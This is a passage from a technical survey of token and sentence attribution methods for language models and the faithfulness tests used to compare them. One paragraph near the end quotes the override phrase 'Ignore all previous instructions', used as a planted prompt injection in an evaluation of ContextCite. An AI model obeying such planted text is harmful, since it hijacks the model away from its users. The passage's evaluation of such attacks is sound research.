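The text must be split into features before they can be scored. FeatureSHAP uses a parser to split source code into statements and GPT-4.1-mini to split written instructions. When GPT-4.1-mini split the same prompt ten times, 86% of the attempts on average produced the most common split, but for some prompts only 20% did. An unstable split makes the scores unstable, because the features being scored change.

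Vitale and colleagues tested whether FeatureSHAP gives credit to irrelevant text. They inserted either a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, or a feature from another prompt, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed identical. They measured the inserted text's share of the credit for four models on two tasks, writing code and summarising it. For comparison, they added up the token scores from TokenSHAP, a Shapley method for tokens. The table gives the range of average shares, where lower is better.

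| Method | Nonsense sentence | Feature from another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 1.0–4.9% | 0.9–3.5% |
| TokenSHAP, summed | 4.1–10.2% | 4.9–12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, reading the prompt and output | not tested | 1.4–3.1% |
| Random scores | 16.1–19.4% | 14.6–19.0% |

FeatureSHAP did better than TokenSHAP in every case, but the test favours FeatureSHAP. The filter shows that the inserted sentence is irrelevant as a whole, but TokenSHAP deletes parts of it, and a fragment can change the output even if the whole sentence doesn't. Since no score is negative, small scores on the sentence's tokens add up and can't cancel out.

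The test may also be partly circular. Vitale and colleagues sample only "essential" combinations of features. If these are the prompts with a single feature missing, the inserted sentence's score measures how much the output changes when that sentence is removed, and the filter has already ensured this change is zero. GPT-5-mini did about as well just by reading the text, so a method can pass this test without any information about how the model responds to changes.

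### What one number per token hides

Larger units still get one score each, which can't show whether two of them work together. Suppose the output is 1 when both features are present and 0 when neither is. Three quite different rules then give the same Shapley values:

| Rule | Only the first | Only the second | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
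| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| Each adds half | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 |

The difference matters to someone trying to remove an error. If the error depends on both features together, deleting either one removes it. If each feature can produce the error alone, the person has to delete both, as with the document that gives a founding year twice.

The last column is the value of both features together, minus the value of each alone, plus the value of neither. With more than two features, this difference depends on which others are present, so the Shapley interaction index averages it:

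$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

In the three-token example, every pair has an index of ½, because the two tokens complete the set only if the third is already there. The pair scores alone don't reveal that the model needs all three, so larger combinations need scores too. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

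SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues described in 2025, can handle inputs of about this size by assuming that only a few combinations of features matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each combination. A term changes sign each time one of its features is masked. SPEX chooses masks that sort the terms into groups, so that most of the large terms are alone in their group. It then changes the masks in a planned way and checks whether each isolated term changes sign. The pattern of sign changes identifies the features in the combination, much as an error-correcting code identifies which bits of a message are wrong.

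SPEX predicted the model's output for masked inputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score. But it needs tens of thousands of model runs to produce a single explanation.

ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the observation that when a large combination matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. It fits a set of small decision trees to the masked runs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the interactions from the trees without running the language model again. It too predicted outputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score.

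The shortcut could miss a combination whose parts have no effect on average. For example, if the output is 1 when exactly one of two tokens is present, adding either token raises the output half the time and lowers it half the time. A tree that looks for one useful feature at a time may find neither token. Also, a good prediction score applies only to the kind of masked input the method used, not to every edit a person might make.

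### Does curvature find what gradients miss?

HETA keeps one score per token but adds information about how the slope itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, define the score of token $i$ as

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

- $M_i$ is a gate. It follows the model's attention weights from token $i$ to the position of the prediction, and also takes into account the size of the vectors that attention passes on. The gates add up to 1.
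- $S_i$ measures curvature, using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the log-probability.
- $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without token $i$ masked.

Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. None of the terms can be negative, so HETA doesn't show whether a token made the output more or less likely.

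The case for using curvature is that a gradient can be close to zero where the output has levelled off. Suppose a word's log-probability is $\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$ and $z$ is 5, so the word has a probability of 99.3%. Lowering $z$ to 0 would lower the log-probability by 0.686. The slope at 5 gives an estimate of only 0.033 for this drop. Adding the curvature raises the estimate to 0.117, which is still far too small. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 recovers all 0.686, as does running the model at both points.

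Curvature doesn't help in one of the paper's own examples, a function that stays at zero until $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2, because its gradient and second derivatives are all zero at (0, 0). The output is zero at both (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1), so there is no change to attribute, but Pramanik and colleagues also fault Integrated Gradients for giving zero scores here.

The curvature term may not capture interactions either. The paper's theoretical appendix uses all the second derivatives that involve token $i$, including those it shares with other tokens, but the formula for estimating $S_i$ uses only those within the token's own embedding. For the product $x_1 x_2$, each input's own second derivative is zero and the shared one contains the whole interaction, so the estimate would miss the interaction.

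Tests of different weights still suggest that curvature is a useful supplement to masking, though a poor replacement for it. The paper reports a faithfulness error of 0.179 with the masking term alone, 0.254 with the curvature term alone and 0.108 with equal weights.

### HETA's results, proofs and running time

In the main results, HETA scored two to five times higher than the best of nine other methods on three datasets with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The measure was how much the model's predictions change when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. HETA also scored highest with the three other models.

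The results reported for a second measure raise doubts. Pramanik and colleagues joined a passage that answers a question to an irrelevant story, then subtracted the story's share of the credit from the share on the relevant words. The shares add up to 1 and HETA's scores are never negative, so the formula as stated can't give a result above 1, yet the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. The paper also describes the labels for the relevant words as human annotations, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them.

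Some properties of HETA have proofs, but they guarantee less than one might hope:

- A token with a gate of zero gets a score of zero. This follows directly from the multiplication, but ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so the gate will rarely be exactly zero.
- A small change to an embedding changes the score by a limited amount, if the model is smooth enough.
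- The error from cheaper versions of the calculation has an upper bound, which depends on quantities that the user would have to measure.
- For a given gate and given terms, the best-fitting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ give the best fit among all such combinations. This is true almost by definition, and it concerns fitted weights rather than the fixed 0.5 in the main tests.

The most important theorem is that HETA has a lower error than gradients or masking alone. Its upper bound on the error can't be right as stated, because it subtracts a term that grows with $\beta$ and so becomes negative when $\beta$ is large enough, which is impossible for an error. The evidence that HETA is more faithful therefore comes from its experiments.

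HETA doesn't satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the total change in log-probability. The paper argues that they approximately do when tokens interact little. But the gates add up to 1, so HETA's total is a weighted average of the tokens' effects rather than their sum.

Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient or perturbation methods. With 512 tokens per input, it took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples, and a simplified Hessian reduced this to 330 seconds. With 2,048 tokens, the full version took 1,230 seconds, and a version that used the simplified Hessian on overlapping windows of text took 580 seconds.

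These times seem too short for the method as described. Masking each of 512 tokens takes 512 runs per example, and each run of a 6-billion-parameter model takes about 6 trillion operations. The masking for 1,000 examples would therefore take the A100 processor in these tests almost three hours at its peak speed. Reusing the calculations for the tokens before the mask would save only about half of that time. The reported times presumably depend on further shortcuts, so anyone planning to use HETA should measure its speed first.

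### How much detail is worth paying for?

For the document with 40 sentences of 20 words, different questions need very different numbers of runs, not counting the run on the intact document:

| What the user wants to know | Runs |
|---|---|
| The effect of deleting each sentence | 40 |
| The same, followed by the words of three sentences | 137 |
| The effect of deleting each word | 800 |
| The interaction of every pair of sentences, with the rest in place | 820 |
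| Every combination of five chosen sentences, with the rest in place | 31 |

Someone checking a false summary usually needs to find the sentence it came from, so word scores add little. A developer who suspects that one instruction cancels another needs to know how the two interact, which individual scores cannot show. Larger units are also easier to read, although the evidence for this is thin. In a survey by Vitale and colleagues, 37 people with a background in software or machine learning gave FeatureSHAP's maps a median of 4 out of 5 for faithfulness and usefulness. But they saw no token-level maps for comparison, and the faithfulness question asked whether they agreed with the highlighting.

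Units needn't follow the layout of the text. CafGa lets users group words by hand, and some methods use concepts instead of passages.

The option in the last row of the table is often the best use of compute. With 31 runs, one can calculate the exact Shapley values of five sentences and all the interactions among them. The five are hard to choose because a ranking from single deletions would leave out two sentences that state the same fact. Searching the document for repeated statements first, and deleting the copies together, helps to avoid this.

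## How is faithfulness tested, and when do the tests mislead?

Running a model on every combination of five sentences directly measures how its output depends on them. This is impossible for a whole document, so researchers make far fewer deletions and check whether the tokens an attribution method ranks highest affect the output more than others. Most of the evidence that one method is more faithful than another comes from these perturbation tests. The results depend on how researchers remove tokens, how many they remove and what they measure afterwards. A poor choice can make random scores appear more faithful than an attribution method's scores.

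### Deletion and insertion curves

Suppose a map for "The capital of France is" ranks the tokens in the order "France", "capital", "is", "of", "The". A deletion curve records the probability of "Paris" as the tester removes tokens in this order. An insertion curve starts with every token blanked out and records the probability as the tester restores them in the same order. With invented numbers:

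| Tokens deleted or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Insertion | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The area under each curve summarises it as one number. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and straight lines join the points, the areas are 0.12 for deletion and 0.64 for insertion. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. The reverse ranking, which deletes "The" first and "France" last, has a deletion area of 0.64, because its deletion curve is the insertion curve above read from right to left.

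Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a single cut-off instead of a whole curve:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{all tokens}) - p(\text{all but the top } k)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{all tokens}) - p(\text{only the top } k)$$

With $k = 1$, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Some papers define one or both the other way round, so readers have to check whether higher or lower is better.

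Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even when the map is good. In the document that gives a company's founding year twice, deleting the top sentence changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is at its worst. Keeping only that sentence preserves the answer, so sufficiency is at its best. The reverse happens when the model needs two clues together, because deleting one destroys the answer but keeping only one isn't enough to preserve it.

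### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen gives one rule for testing an attribution under any contract. The tester perturbs only the eligible features, leaves unchanged everything the contract holds fixed, and measures the change in the explained quantity that the contract specifies. For the prompt-conditioned map of "noir", the tester deletes "black" and other prompt words, leaves "Le chien est" in place, and recomputes the log-probability of "noir".

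If the tester makes the French words eligible for deletion too, the map will score badly. It gives those words zero, so the test deletes them last, although they are the best predictors of the next token. That result would count against the map only if the map was meant to answer the local question. In a diffusion model whose eligible features are passes, the tester has to disturb a pass instead of deleting tokens.

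When the output is a whole passage, the rule requires re-scoring the original text under the altered prompt. If the model writes new text instead, someone has to judge how much of the original content remains, so the result depends on the judge as well as on the attribution map.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same selections. They turned Wikipedia infoboxes into lists of one-fact sentences and had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies from them. Several methods then selected the prompt sentences behind one target sentence of a biography. The researchers gave the model only the selected sentences, then only the rest of the prompt. The score is the target's survival in the first case minus its survival in the second, so higher is better.

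| Selection method | New text, judged by entailment | New text, judged by similarity | Original sentence, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for matching words | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using only the model's text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Network trained to select sentences | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

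The entailment column uses another model to test whether the new biography implies the original sentence. The columns use different scales, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared across them, but the order of the methods also changes. Text search does worse than Llama's own explanation in the first column and better than every other method in the last.

Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard. They object that re-scoring is circular because it favours methods that use log-probabilities to find the sentences. Circularity is a fair concern when a method and its test make the same deletions, but it can't explain why text search, which uses no log-probabilities, has the largest gap under re-scoring. They attribute this gap to verbatim phrasing, which makes sense because a prompt that contains a phrase usually makes the phrase more likely. Anyone asking why the model used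 those words should count this as a real influence, though a reader who only cares whether the biography states the same fact should prefer the entailment test.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A deletion curve can't distinguish between two possible causes of a drop in probability. The model may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to an out-of-distribution input, such as a sentence with half its tokens blanked out.

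One answer is to fill the gaps with plausible words. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, a model trained to guess missing words. It measures how far the target's probability falls, then raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, each replaced token's running score rises by 1.39 and every other token's falls by 1.39. The method repeats this with new random choices until it can replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens and the target is still among the three most probable tokens for the model being explained.

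A model that predicts replacements well can restore the deleted word, as with "Faso" after "Burkina". When Zhao and Shan used random words as replacements instead, the resulting maps scored higher on one of their two faithfulness measures for all six models, and on the other for four of the six. Random replacement took roughly 9 to 35 times as many rounds as plausible replacement, which may account for the higher scores. Plausible replacements made the method faster, but these results give no reason to think they made the maps more faithful.

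The two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, are another answer to the same objection. They are "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that mask tokens at random, in proportion to their scores. In Zhao and Shan's version, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of the numbers in its embedding when the test retains important tokens, and about 20% when the test removes them. The test then compares the model's predictions for the next token:

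$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Each $H$ is a distance from the prediction for the intact input. $H_{\text{keep}}$ is the distance after retaining tokens in line with their scores, $H_{\text{remove}}$ the distance after removing them in line with their scores, and $H_0$ the distance after setting the whole input to zero. Higher is better for both measures. The distance is the Hellinger distance,

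$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{q_w}\right)^2}$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

Zhao and Shan chose to measure changes across the whole vocabulary because the probability of one particular token often dropped to almost nothing under any perturbation, so the test couldn't distinguish good attribution maps from bad ones. Under Nguyen's matching rule, however, this measure is a poor match for a map that explains the logit of a single token. Also, an embedding with a fifth of its numbers missing doesn't represent a real word any more than an empty one does.

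A third approach disturbs the input so little that the model keeps its prediction. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time and finds the largest amount that leaves the most probable next token unchanged. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records how far the prediction's probability falls. If the largest amounts for three tokens are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, each token gets noise of strength 0.2.

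Adding a little noise to a word keeps the input close to the original, but the score then measures sensitivity to a small change, as a gradient does. The output may barely change under this noise even if removing the word would change it a lot.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser with nine other methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average faithfulness, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of each method's score to the score of random attributions.

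| Task | Noiser | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a factual sentence | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| Predicting a related word despite a distracting sentence | 5.07 | 3.01 |
| Continuing a Wikipedia text | 5.58 | 3.67 |

Noiser came first in all 18 combinations of task and model. Part of the middle row is unreliable. For eight of the nine other methods, the paper reports scores for two different Gemma models that are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

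Noiser did less well when Llama-3.3-70B had to guess the missing word from the half of the prompt's words that each method ranked highest. It guessed correctly 45% of the time with Noiser's words and 51% of the time with those chosen by occlusion, which deletes one part of the input at a time. This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because the words that help one model guess the answer may not be the ones another model used.

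Training a model on masked inputs would bring such inputs within its training distribution, but it changes the model under study. The other approaches keep the original model, though their inputs are still somewhat unnatural.

### Higher scores keep more words

Noiser's faithfulness score is the sum of Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and both measures can favour a method just because its scores are higher on average. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that such a method retains more of the input in one test and removes more of it in the other, which can raise its result on both. In the extreme case, a map that gives every token a score of 1 retains the entire input in the first test and removes all of it in the second, so it gets 1 on both measures even though it doesn't distinguish between any two tokens.

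The effect was large on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores also got a Soft-NS of 0.132, and none of the six established methods in that comparison exceeded 0.089.

A small example shows how the correction works. Suppose one method gives four tokens the scores (0.81, 0.25, 0.04, 0.04), and another gives the square roots of those scores, (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2). The rankings are the same, but the first method retains 28.5% of the tokens on average and the second retains 45%. Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the mean retention equals a target $\pi$:

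$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For a target of 45%, the first map needs $\alpha = ½$ and the second needs $\alpha = 1$. Both maps become (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), so they get the same result, as they do for any other target.

The correction removes differences that come from raising the scores to a power, but not those that come from rescaling them. For example, halving the second map gives (0.45, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1), and matching its retention to 45% turns this into about (0.67, 0.50, 0.32, 0.32), so the halved map gets a different test from the original. Testers should therefore report how they converted the scores to the range from 0 to 1 and how they handled negative ones.

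Huang and Chan tested eight methods and random scores on five datasets, with 19 retention targets from 5% to 95%. One method is their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing removes one token's information at a time. The table gives the average area under the corrected curves for most of the methods, and a higher area is better.

| Method | Llama, Soft-NS | Llama, Soft-NC | Mistral, Soft-NS | Mistral, Soft-NC |
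|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

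Grad-ELLM has the highest Soft-NC on both models, but no method has the highest Soft-NS on both. Huang and Chan suggest that Grad-ELLM covers more of the relevant evidence, while methods such as input times gradient are better at finding the few most important words.

Grad-ELLM's lead is fragile. On Llama it depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average Soft-NC score falls to 0.55, slightly behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. The methods' scores on BoolQ range from about 1.6 to 2.4, and a score above 1 means that partial masking moved the prediction further than blanking out the entire input did. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, using its results on these same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

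The more serious problem is that random scores, even after the correction, have a higher Soft-NC than attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on Llama. On one set of film-review sentences with Mistral, they beat all eight real methods. Soft-NS separates real methods from random scores more reliably, at least on average.

The tester must also choose whether to let the model's attention weights change when part of the input is masked. Huang and Chan repeated the tests with the weights held at their values for the intact input. On Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on Llama but stayed first on Mistral. Like freezing the choice of experts, holding attention fixed changes what the test measures, which is then only the information at each token and not the token's influence on how the model processes the others.

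Noiser's comparison used the uncorrected measures, so some of its lead may come from how much text its scores retain. Repeating the comparison with the same amount of text retained for each method would show how much of the lead comes from this difference.

Tests on whole sentences can have the same bias. Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score, so different methods can select different numbers of sentences. A method that selected the entire prompt would get a perfect gap of 1 in their re-scoring test. Their random selections are deliberately sparse, which probably explains part of the large negative gaps.

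### Can incomplete scores rank tokens well?

Integrated Gradients left a large completeness residual on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, but Nguyen found that its rankings still beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The tests perturbed 12 positions and compared each ranking with five random orders. The residual correlated only weakly with the margin over random (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Larger residuals went with slightly worse rankings, but the residual is a poor predictor of how good a ranking is.

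This is possible because the two checks test different properties. If a method reports exactly half of every correct score, its ranking is perfect but half of the total is missing. The ranking is enough for a user who wants to know which words to inspect first, but a user who wants to know whether the document mattered at all needs the correct total.

However, beating a random order is a low standard. If only one of 12 tokens affects the output, a method that places that token at random among its top six will beat the average of five random orders about 89% of the time. A pass rate of 91% is therefore compatible with a fairly crude ranking, and Nguyen's claim that the test shows the rankings to be correct is too strong.

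Some of the success may come from the marker that opens the input, which received much of the credit on the chat template in Nguyen's experiment. Models tend to give this marker a lot of attention although it has no content. Deleting it may disrupt the whole computation, so a ranking that places it near the top could do well in a deletion test without identifying any useful part of the question.

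A stricter test would compare the ranking with a simple rule, such as deleting the most recent tokens first, or with another method under the same contract. Walker and Ewetz made the second kind of comparison, between CAGE and its own base scores before propagation.

A method's results can depend heavily on who runs the comparison. ReAGent beat seven other methods on most of Zhao and Shan's tests, but Huang and Chan found it barely better than random in an ordinary deletion test on Llama. They measured how often deletions changed the predicted label, and the area under the resulting curve was 0.237 for ReAGent and 0.231 for random scores, where higher is better. They limited ReAGent to 32 rounds to save time, so its score may understate what the method can do.

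### Facts the model already knows

Removal tests assume that deleting a sentence deletes the information in it. Suppose a prompt says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the model repeats this in a biography. If the tester deletes the sentence, the model will probably still write "Warsaw", because it learned the fact in training and the tester can't delete it from the weights. The test then counts against an attribution map that credits the sentence, even if the model had copied the city from it.

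Rezaee and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge explains why removing sentences had a limited effect in their tests, although they had told the models to use only the facts in the prompt. After they removed the sentences selected by each method that uses only text, and not the model's internals or probabilities, Llama's new biographies still scored between 0.42 and 0.54 for entailment of the target sentence. The score was 0.65 after randomly selected sentences were removed. Stored knowledge would produce this pattern for well-known people.

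The measure Rezaee and colleagues use may also contribute. The judging model can normally answer that a text entails a sentence, contradicts it or does neither, but they discard the third answer and compare only the first two. A new biography that omits the fact can therefore score near one half. Reporting the third answer separately would distinguish remembered facts from missing ones.

Changing a fact in the prompt is often more informative than deleting it. If the prompt says that Curie was born in Kraków and the model writes "Kraków", the sentence determines the city despite what the model learned in training. If the model still writes "Warsaw", its stored knowledge has overridden the prompt. Like any choice of baseline, the replacement slightly changes what the test measures. This test would miss whether the sentence led the model to mention a birthplace at all.

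### Tests with a planted answer

A tester can also build examples in which the correct attribution is known in advance. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. The tester adds a shortcut to the training data, such as a meaningless word that appears only in positive reviews. After training, the tester confirms that the model uses the word, then checks whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

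Invented facts serve a similar purpose for language models, since the model can't know them from its original training. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a model's uncertainty, uses questions about fictional conditions, each in two versions, with and without a test result that distinguishes the conditions. Related conditions never appear in both the training and test sets. The version without the result also serves as a baseline, so the attribution explains the difference that the result makes. The two versions don't match perfectly, because adding the result can shift the position of all the later text. *XU-RS* compares baselines on four such pairs, enough to expose errors in a calculation but too few to estimate how often a method finds the planted result.

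The Long-Range Agreement dataset, which Vafa and colleagues created in 2021, uses real facts. In one example, the writer lands in Japan, has a dream about a grandmother, and is staying in the capital, and the model should predict "Tokyo" as the next word. The attribution should pick out "Japan", the planted word, and ignore the sentence about the dream, which is a distraction. Zhao and Shan tested several methods on this dataset with a 354-million-parameter GPT-2 model. The table gives the share of examples in which each method's top tokens included the planted word, and the share in which they included nothing from the distracting sentence.

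| Method | Planted word found | Distraction avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated Gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 94% | 71% |
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |

Both columns are necessary because attention rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, almost always avoids the distraction but usually misses the planted word.

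ReAGent and plain attention perform almost equally on the planted-word test, but on the same model and dataset, Soft-NC gave ReAGent 4.0 and attention −0.2, on a logarithmic scale where 0 matches random attributions. Both tests are meant to measure faithfulness, so at least one measures it poorly in this case. The uncorrected Soft-NC is more likely to be at fault, because it depends on the overall size of the attribution scores, while the planted-word test uses only their ranking.

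The planted answer isn't certain either. Zhao and Shan kept only examples where the model predicted the same word with and without the distraction, but the distraction could still have changed that word's probability. Giving the distraction a small amount of credit would then be accurate. The filter also doesn't confirm that the model used "Japan". Replacing "Japan" with "France" and checking that the model predicts "Paris" would confirm this.

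### Scrambling the model's weights

Another check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for image classifiers, changes the model instead of the text. The tester replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and computes a new attribution map at each stage. If the map reflects what the model learned, it should differ more and more from the original. A method that only traces the outlines of objects will produce much the same map even after the weights are randomised.

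*Playing the network backward* (2026) applies this check to 565 images. It compares the maps by the rank correlation of their score sizes and by the similarity of the shapes in them. Scrambling can make the output stop depending on the image. When this happens, LIME and KernelSHAP return a flat map, and the paper sets the similarity to zero by convention.

For generated text, the tester should keep the original words and explain the same token in both the original and scrambled models, because a scrambled model would write nonsense. High similarity between the two attribution maps would suggest that they follow features such as word position or the size of the embeddings. If the tester leaves the embeddings unscrambled, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the Integrated Gradients formula stays the same and can preserve part of the pattern.

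A method that fails the check is unsuitable for explaining what a model has learned. Passing is weak evidence that a method is suitable, because a program that returns new random scores every time would also pass.

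## Can faithfulness be guaranteed within a stated error?

Each score can be read as a prediction of how much the model's output will change if the scored text is deleted. If a sentence has a score of 3, deleting it should lower the explained quantity by about 3, and running the model once more without the sentence shows how far off the prediction is. The scrambled-weights check does not compare scores with changes in the output.

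### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built an attribution method on this idea. It explains a model's response to a question about a document, and the features are usually the document's sentences. The method has four steps:

1. Keep each sentence with probability ½ and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability of the original response given what remains.
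3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the response's probability from which sentences are present.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores. Because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1 but sums of scores can, the linear model predicts the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $f(v)$ is the probability of the response, $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

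In one example, 32 runs were enough for ContextCite to handle a document with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as $k \log d$, so for the same $k$, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only about doubles the number of runs.

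ContextCite explains one statement within a response by holding the earlier part of the response fixed. This contract suited the false passage "Ana Ruiz", but it has the same limitation here. Suppose a model reads a person's year of birth in a document and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may get no credit from the document, because the first already contains the year.

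### How good are the predictions?

The linear datamodeling score tests the predictions on new random deletions. For each deletion, one adds up the scores of the remaining sentences and computes the actual probability of the response given those sentences. The result is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, which is 1 if both rank the deletions in the same order.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. The Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences, so deleting them one at a time took about five times as many runs as ContextCite. Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite's predictions were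 worse when the features were words rather than sentences, perhaps because a statement depends on more words than sentences and words depend more on each other.

A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the errors are small, since doubling every score would leave it unchanged. It can also hide a serious mistake, as in the document that gives a company's founding year twice. Suppose the response has log-odds of 3 if at least one of the two sentences is present and −2 if both are missing. The best linear fit gives each sentence a score of 2.5:

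| Sentences present | Actual log-odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −0.75 |
| One of the two | 3 | 1.75 |
| Both | 3 | 4.25 |

The fit correctly predicts that deleting both sentences lowers the log-odds by 5. It also predicts that deleting only one lowers them by 2.5, when that changes nothing. The linear datamodeling score is still 0.82 if all four combinations of kept and deleted sentences are equally common.

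Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when several sources repeat the same information. They suggest testing it on a few deletions held out of the fit. Measuring the size of the errors on these deletions, and not just how well the model ranks them, gives a modest statistical guarantee. For example, if all 32 held-out predictions fall within a tolerance chosen beforehand, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 9% of such deletions would have errors above it.

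That guarantee covers only the kind of deletion used in the test, which removes about half the document at random. In the founding-year example, every prediction is off by exactly 1.25, so the fit would always pass with a tolerance of 1.25. But the predicted effect of deleting one sentence is off by 2.5, because it is the difference between two predictions whose errors have opposite signs. A guarantee for single deletions therefore requires a test that deletes one sentence at a time.

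ContextCite also gave planted instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", the top score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York. ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire first, above the planted attack. The model does refuse to discuss that sentence, so the sentence, rather than the attack, may have caused the refusal.

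With 32 deletions, an explanation takes about 32 times as much compute as the original response. The deletions can be run in parallel, and their results can be reused for every statement in the response.

### Learning from attention

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) moves most of this computation into a single round of training for each language model. Its method, AT2, uses the attention weights the model already computes as it generates text. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the field goal distances, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads mixes the useful ones with others that don't help attribution.

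AT2 instead learns how much to rely on each head:

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

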